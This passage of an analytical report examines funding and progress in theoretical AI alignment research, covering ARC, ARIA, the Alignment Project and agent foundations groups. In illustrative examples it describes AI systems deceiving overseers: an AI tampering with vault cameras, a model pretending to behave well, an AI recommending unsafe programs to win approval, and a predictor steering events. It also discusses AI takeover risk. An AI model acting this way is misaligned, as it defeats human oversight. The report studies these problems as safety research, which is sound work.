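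A shortage of grantmakers could explain why technical grants fell after 2022 even though Open Philanthropy still considered the subject a top priority. The shortage would limit grants for experiments too, so it doesn't by itself explain why theory's share is small, but some theory takes especially long to assess. Dewey's 100 hours on MIRI led to a $500,000 grant, or $5,000 per hour of his time, not counting the other reviewers. At that rate, one person working 2,000 hours a year could approve $10 million in grants, far less than the $43.4 million Barnes found for 2023. A grantmaker that busy has a reason to prefer projects that are quick to judge, though Cotra didn't say she chose grants this way.

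### Worst-case theory at the Alignment Research Center

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a useful test of whether belief in prosaic alignment leads people away from theory. According to *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?*, its theoretical work is about prosaic alignment. Its early research was on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report the information it holds. For example, an AI guarding a diamond in a vault might keep the diamond safe, or it might tamper with the cameras so that they still show a diamond after a theft. People watching the cameras would see the same picture in both cases, so rewarding the AI when the cameras show the diamond could teach it to tamper with them.

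ARC's proposed solution relies on what it calls heuristic explanations, which are mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does. They are less strict than proofs, and people would not be able to read them, but a computer could use them to predict what the network will do on untested inputs.

ARC researcher Mike Winer illustrates the idea with prime factors. Each number below 2³⁰, or about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. One way to estimate the average score is to check 1,000 random numbers, which typically gives an error of about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Another is to assume that each number is equally likely to score +1 or −1, independently of the others. The estimate is then 0, and checking 1,000 numbers barely changes it because they are such a small part of the total. If the assumptions are right, the typical error is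 about 1/√2³⁰, or 0.00003, roughly a thousand times smaller.

The assumptions could be wrong if the scores follow a hidden pattern. ARC is betting that every such pattern has a reason, which researchers could find and add to the estimate.

ARC has an algorithm that reads the parameters of a simple type of neural network and estimates its average output on random inputs, using less computation than sampling would need for the same accuracy. This works on average for networks with random parameters, but training gives a network a great deal of structure, so ARC wants to record that structure as it forms and use it to correct the estimate. Developers could then estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, and keep training it until the estimate was low enough. Ordinary tests could easily miss such behaviour. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have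 a 99.9% chance of finding nothing.

Winer acknowledges that the team does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to record structure and use it, and that it has spent little time on what exactly a model should be aligned to. He also can't say how ARC would detect that a model had produced a good result for the wrong reasons, as the diamond problem requires.

### The center's money and staff

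According to the EA Forum's entry on ARC, Open Philanthropy had given it just over $260,000 by July 2022. The $1.25 million award that November brought the total to about $1.5 million, or a tenth of the money paid out through the 2021 call. The staff figures below for 2022 and 2025 are McAleese's estimates. ARC lists its current researchers on its website.

| Year | Money | Theory researchers |
|---|---|---|
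| 2021 | | Christiano founds the center |
| 2022 | Over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July, then $1.25 million over two years | 2 |
| 2023 | Evaluations team becomes METR | |
| 2025 | $4.55 million to METR | 4 |
| 2026 | | 5, including Christiano |

Kindora, a directory of grantmakers, lists the payment to METR as a program spin-off. Its date for the payment may be wrong, since METR became independent in 2023. The payment is three times Open Philanthropy's 2022 total for ARC, so a large part of ARC's money did not pay for theory.

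METR and ARC's theory team were once part of the same organization, but by 2025 METR had almost eight times as many staff. They shared a founder and some early funding, so those can't explain the gap. Governments and AI companies have an immediate use for tests of current models, while nobody can yet use ARC's theory to make a model safer.

### Matolcsi's criticism and Christiano's reply

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical that its full plan could work. He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside a model. A model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama" because of events in the world, so any explanation of the model has to include that pairing as a plain fact about its data. But if the explanation could also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a plain fact, it would not reveal a model that was only pretending.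 Matolcsi saw no clear way to allow the first and rule out the second.

He also feared that a search for explanations would waste computing power. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. The search might work out the theory of gravity, which the model hasn't learned, and run out of computing power before it reached anything dangerous.

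ARC recommended Matolcsi's criticism on its website. Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, agreed that the plan was daunting. He thought a formal way of explaining neural networks would probably be useful even if the rest of the plan failed, but conceded that any realistic use would have to deal with the problem of plain facts.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its plan. It now tries to explain everything that a network computes. The only facts it accepts without explanation are facts about outside data, and it prefers the simplest of these. For example, it is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for something simpler that underlies it. Christiano also thought that ARC no longer needed to decide in advance which facts deserved the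 most effort. He called the new answers bolder and easier to prove wrong, but not necessarily more comforting. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge them.

One ARC researcher wrote that progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022. But ARC can't yet fully explain some very small trained networks, which it treats as test cases.

### Why supporters of prosaic alignment pay for theory

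Between his two periods at ARC, Christiano was for part of the time technical lead of the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) explains why he went back to theory. He thinks his 2016 essay on prosaic alignment describes the AI of 2026 well, and he expects even less change on the path from here to broadly superhuman AI. But he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before then.

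He also thinks these methods could all fail together. Very capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details. Monitoring may stop working once people can't recognize a harmful action even when someone points it out. Better tests might reveal the problem without showing how to fix it. People would then have months or years to find a new approach in the middle of a crisis, and Christiano wants some of the thinking done beforehand.

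He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Allowing for smaller benefits too, he estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. He considers that exceptional value for such a small group. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which would be unusually fast feedback for alignment theory.

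Christiano now thinks that the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with a little effort on fundamentally new methods, so he does not want the whole field to follow him. He also accepts one of the main arguments against joining ARC, that existing methods may well be good enough in principle and fail only because developers apply them badly. Someone who finds that likely would do more good by improving those methods.

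A funder who agreed with Christiano would therefore pay mostly for experiments and keep a small amount for worst-case theory, much as Open Philanthropy did in 2022. In 2016, the advisers objected that agent foundations had little to offer if advanced AI came from deep learning. That objection doesn't apply to ARC, which studies neural networks. The expectation that deep learning would produce advanced AI can help explain why Open Philanthropy hesitated over agent foundations, but it was not a reason to avoid all theory.

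Even theory that fit this expectation grew slowly. ARC's theory team grew from two researchers to four between 2022 and 2025, while the number of researchers at safety organizations tripled. One or two more hires would have matched that growth, and ARC may have found few people able to do the work. Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues this work.

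## New money for formal and theoretical work after 2023

While ARC's theory team grew from two researchers to four, government agencies began funding mathematical safety research on a much larger scale. Britain's ARIA put £59 million (about $74 million) into one programme, and the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, raised £27 million. This money has probably reversed part of theory's decline by the middle count, but it has changed very little by the narrow count because hardly any of it went to agent foundations.

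### What the funded theorists want to prove

ARIA mainly funds work on formal guarantees, which are proofs that a system meets a written requirement. According to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, researchers have to model the system and its surroundings, specify which behaviour is acceptable, and produce a certificate showing that the system meets the specification. The specification might, for example, limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

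One type of certificate is a supermartingale, a score that never rises on average as the system runs. Suppose a backup battery holds 10 units of charge. In the model, it gains a unit each hour with probability 2/3, loses one with probability 1/3, and never fills up. A battery with x units gets a score of 2⁻ˣ, so an empty battery scores 1 and this one scores 1/1,024. Gaining a unit halves the score and losing one doubles it, so the expected score after an hour is (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 2) = 1 times the current score. If a score can't be negative and doesn't rise on average, its chance of ever reaching 1 is no greater than its starting value. The battery therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever running out.

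Finding a suitable score can be very hard, especially if a neural network controls the system, but checking one is much easier. ARIA wants AI to search for certificates and a small, trusted program to check them, so that nobody has to trust the AI. People still have to trust the model of the world, because a valid proof may not hold for the real system if the model is wrong. If the battery really loses charge with probability 0.4, its chance of running out is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or 1.7%, about 18 times the certified limit.

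An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a way of training or supervising AI works given enough resources, such as computing power or human judgement. For example, if judges each identify the right answer 60% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote of 11 judges is wrong about 25% of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong about 2% of the time. Adding more judges can make the error as small as desired. But if an AI finds an argument that misleads all of them in the same way, adding judges won't help.

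An asymptotic guarantee for debate would hold only if the debaters had enough training and the human judges had no shared blind spot, and developers might not be able to work out from the theorem how much training is enough. In this respect, the guarantee would be more like the long-run guarantees of logical induction than the battery's certificate, which gives a number for a particular system.

Theorists also try to prove limits on what any alignment method can do. Game theorists often study how agents update their beliefs by exchanging messages, but they rarely count the messages. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a forum post that presents two papers, uses complexity theory to study how much information agents must exchange before they agree. Such a result could show that an alignment method needs more communication than people could manage.

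### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024) invited researchers to develop the mathematical languages in which people and AI systems would write models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory awards, of which 15 are active and seven closed. It gives no amounts, and some of the closed projects may simply have finished.

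Only one of the 22, Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", belongs in the narrow count, and it is among the closed projects. The others first appear in the middle count because ARIA chose them to help build languages for formal guarantees. They include Mirco Giacobbe's project at Birmingham on supermartingale certificates and several on category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together. They also include Fernando Rosas's project at Sussex, which uses computational mechanics. Such work would usually first appear in the broad count, but Rosas is applying it to models of the world rather than the inside of a trained network.

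A headcount by organization can miss much of the theoretical work these awards fund. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts one FTE at ARIA and omits most of the researchers ARIA funds. If each of the 21 projects other than Kosoy's employed one full-time researcher, the middle count for 2025 would rise from 13 to 34 and theory's share from 2.2% to 5.4%. However, many of these researchers would probably describe their field as logic or programming languages, so including them depends on accepting ARIA's account of the purpose of their work.

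ARIA also planned to pay for machine learning. Its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered one organization an £18 million grant to train AI systems to use the mathematical tools, with applications due on 1 October 2025. ARIA never awarded the grant. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills the grant was meant to develop. He told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not turn down every applicant, and the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

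Ammann, who later replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that ARIA moved the £18 million to its tooling work. Progress in language models therefore led ARIA to take money out of machine learning, while usable models seem to have had the opposite effect on the rest of the field. But tooling covers software, ways for people to review AI's work, and social questions as well as theory, so the theorists may have received little of the money.

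The same progress also led ARIA to seek quicker practical results. Dalrymple now expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought, and wanted projects with faster feedback. His leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. An American military research programme had already produced verified software that withstood sustained attack by testers, including on a helicopter that carried people.

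ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives another reason for the change. The original plan was to show that society could use powerful AI through a "gatekeeper", which would release the AI's output only with a proof of safety. The plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. ARIA cancelled a planned funding round for uses such as energy grids and supply chains but let existing projects finish.

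By late 2026 the main open call of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme was for security software. On its funding page, ARIA invites teams to build components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while another team tries to break them. ARIA has also moved the programme from a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". A verified firewall could limit the damage from a hostile AI, but it wouldn't make any AI pursue what its developers intend. Some of ARIA's spending from 2026 onwards should therefore not count as alignment research under a strict definition.

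### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project has stayed closer to alignment. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave less than that, roughly $12 million, to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. New backers raised the Alignment Project's total to £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

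*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the fund deliberately chose subjects that "the AI safety community currently underrates". Much of this work is theoretical. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists the subjects roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. According to ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project*, the list starts with information theory and cryptography, followed by complexity theory, economic and game theory, and probabilistic methods.

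The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor's help before expert reviewers assessed them in depth. Open Philanthropy could not have run such a process in 2023, when one person was responsible for most of its technical grants. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company's money did not change the selection and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could afford.

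Recipients and their funders have described some of the awards in enough detail to classify them. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) covers four in Canada, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* two, and TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) one. The AI Security Institute highlighted three more to illustrate the range of the awards.

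| Recipient | Project | First count to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Provable limits on misbehaviour by groups of AI agents | Middle |
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Rules and incentives for AI systems | Middle |
| Alex Smolin (Toulouse) and Piotr Dworczak (Northwestern) | Economic design of interactions between people and AI | Middle |
| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | A mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system | Broad |
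| John Duchi (Stanford) and colleagues | What data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Broad |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | A training algorithm with more predictable results | Broad |
| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | A statistical theory of corrective fine-tuning | Broad |
| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Simulated physics data for testing theories of how networks learn | Broad |
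| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | Estimates of failures too rare for ordinary tests to find | None |
| LawZero | An AI system that predicts without pursuing goals | None |

The narrow count includes none of the ten awards, the middle count three, and the broad count eight. The broad count would fall to six if the projects by Duchi's team and Kahn turned out to be mainly empirical. The economists' projects resemble the proofs about debate because they use idealized agents to design ways of managing AI. These ten awards may not be typical of all 60, since their recipients or funders chose to publicize them.

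Bergemann and Morris's project draws on information design, the study of what someone will reveal to influence another person's decision. Suppose an overseer approves a program only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe, and 30% of an AI's programs are safe. If the AI reported honestly, the overseer would approve only that 30%. To get more programs approved, the AI could instead recommend every safe program and three in seven of the unsafe ones. The overseer would then approve 60% of the programs, half of them unsafe, even if they knew how the AI chose its recommendations. Economists can work out which rules for the AI's reports would make it reveal more.

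In February 2026 the UK government expected the fund to open a second round that summer. Applications are now closed, however, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Programmes that pay mainly for experiments

Some funders describe mostly empirical work in terms of guarantees. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), announced a $20 million programme with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and described the aim as finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems. But *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a forum post about the announcement, calls the subject "empirical AI safety research" and mentions topics such as anomaly detection.

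The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. ExecutiveGov's examples include safety-aware learning algorithms and a method for training agents to follow a specification. The specification project might involve proofs that would qualify for the middle count, but the description is too short to tell. NSF has since archived the programme, so it no longer offers new grants.

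Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, started its AI safety programme with about $10 million for 27 projects. According to Schmidt Sciences, Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, said that philanthropy, AI companies and governments were all underfunding the science of AI safety. His argument supports more research of every kind, but the programme's later call, *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*, concentrates on existing systems. Its first question is why leading models still learn goals that fail in new circumstances.

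Theorists could apply to study that question, with grants of up to $5 million over three years, enough to pay for a large group. Schmidt Sciences took proposals until 17 May 2026 and planned to decide over the summer. One award from the previous year does not belong in any of the three counts. It gives $300,000 to Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington to study whether language models reason towards conclusions they favour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).

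LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, combines a theoretical argument with a plan to train a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. One danger is that a predictor could learn to make its predictions come true. If it published a prediction that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training that rewarded the correct prediction would then teach the predictor to influence events.

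*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes to avoid this by never training the system on the consequences of its own published predictions. The predictor could still forecast those consequences, as well as other people's plans and lies, but training would never reward it for causing them. Arguments about such a predictor concern an idealized system, and a theorem about how it should reason could be included even in the narrow count. But LawZero's Alignment Project award pays for designing and building the system, including a component that tracks where information came from and how reliable it is.

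### Money announced, awarded and spent

| Programme | Announced | Awarded | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 22 theory projects, without published amounts | At least the 22 projects by the middle count |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Over £27 million to more than 60 projects | Three of ten sampled awards by the middle count, eight by the broad count |
| NSF | $20 million | $10.9 million in the first round | Unclear, probably a minority |
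| Schmidt Sciences | About $10 million at launch, and perhaps $20 million for 2026 | 27 projects at launch | Unclear, probably a minority |

If the sampled awards were typical and all the same size, theory would receive about £8 million of the Alignment Project's money by the middle count and £22 million by the broad count. The actual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, so a few large ones could change either figure substantially. Theorists may also need less money than people who run experiments, which would make theory's share of the money smaller than its share of the awards.

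The sums announced don't always match the awards. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, said it had committed $1 million to the four Canadian projects, but each receives $165,000 for one year, or $660,000 in total. Extending all four for a second year would bring the total to $1.32 million. The awards date from February 2026, so some of the money is probably still unspent.

The four programmes' totals also overlap, because ARIA and Schmidt Sciences both support the Alignment Project, and Open Philanthropy's $5 million is part of NSF's $20 million. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is now larger than any of the four totals and more than twice ARIA's budget. It will pay for both theory and experiments.

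### What agent foundations receives

Kosoy runs the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where she works with Alex Appel. They are trying to develop a mathematical theory of agents that could eventually be used to prove whether an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. Kosoy's undated funding appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, reports that the group spent about $400,000 in the previous year.

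Part of the research deals with traps, which are mistakes that an agent can't undo. In standard theories of learning, an agent can often try everything and learn from the results, but an agent that tries an irreversible action may never get to use what it learned. Another part deals with how a learner can take advantage of a world made of reusable parts. For example, someone who learns ten adjectives and ten nouns can understand a hundred phrases that combine them. Kosoy hopes that a theory of this kind of learning would explain why deep learning works as well as it does, or lead to competing methods with stronger guarantees.

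CORAL's money came from ARIA, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them decides where it goes. Several of these sources now look unreliable. ARIA lists Kosoy's project as closed, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers have decided to close the fund, and MIRI works mainly on communications and policy. The appeal for about a year's salary and costs for a third researcher raised nothing.

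CORAL spends about $200,000 a year per researcher. If Dovetail Research and Orthogonal, the other two agent foundations groups in the 2025 headcount, spend at the same rate, the three groups' eight FTE would need about $1.6 million a year. ARIA's £59 million averages about $21 million a year over the programme's three and a half years, or 13 times that amount. Independent researchers such as Demski, who was looking for funding after he left MIRI, would add to the $1.6 million, but matching ARIA would take more than a hundred people at CORAL's costs.

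Other support for agent foundations consists mostly of training and conferences. MATS included the subject in its theory track for autumn 2026, and ILIAD runs a conference for theorists. These may help people enter the field, but a newcomer who finishes a MATS placement still needs an employer or a grant. The large funding programmes mostly chose people who already had university posts in established subjects such as economics, statistics and logic. Funders can judge these people partly by their records in those subjects, whereas agent foundations has few professors and its researchers publish much of their work on forums.
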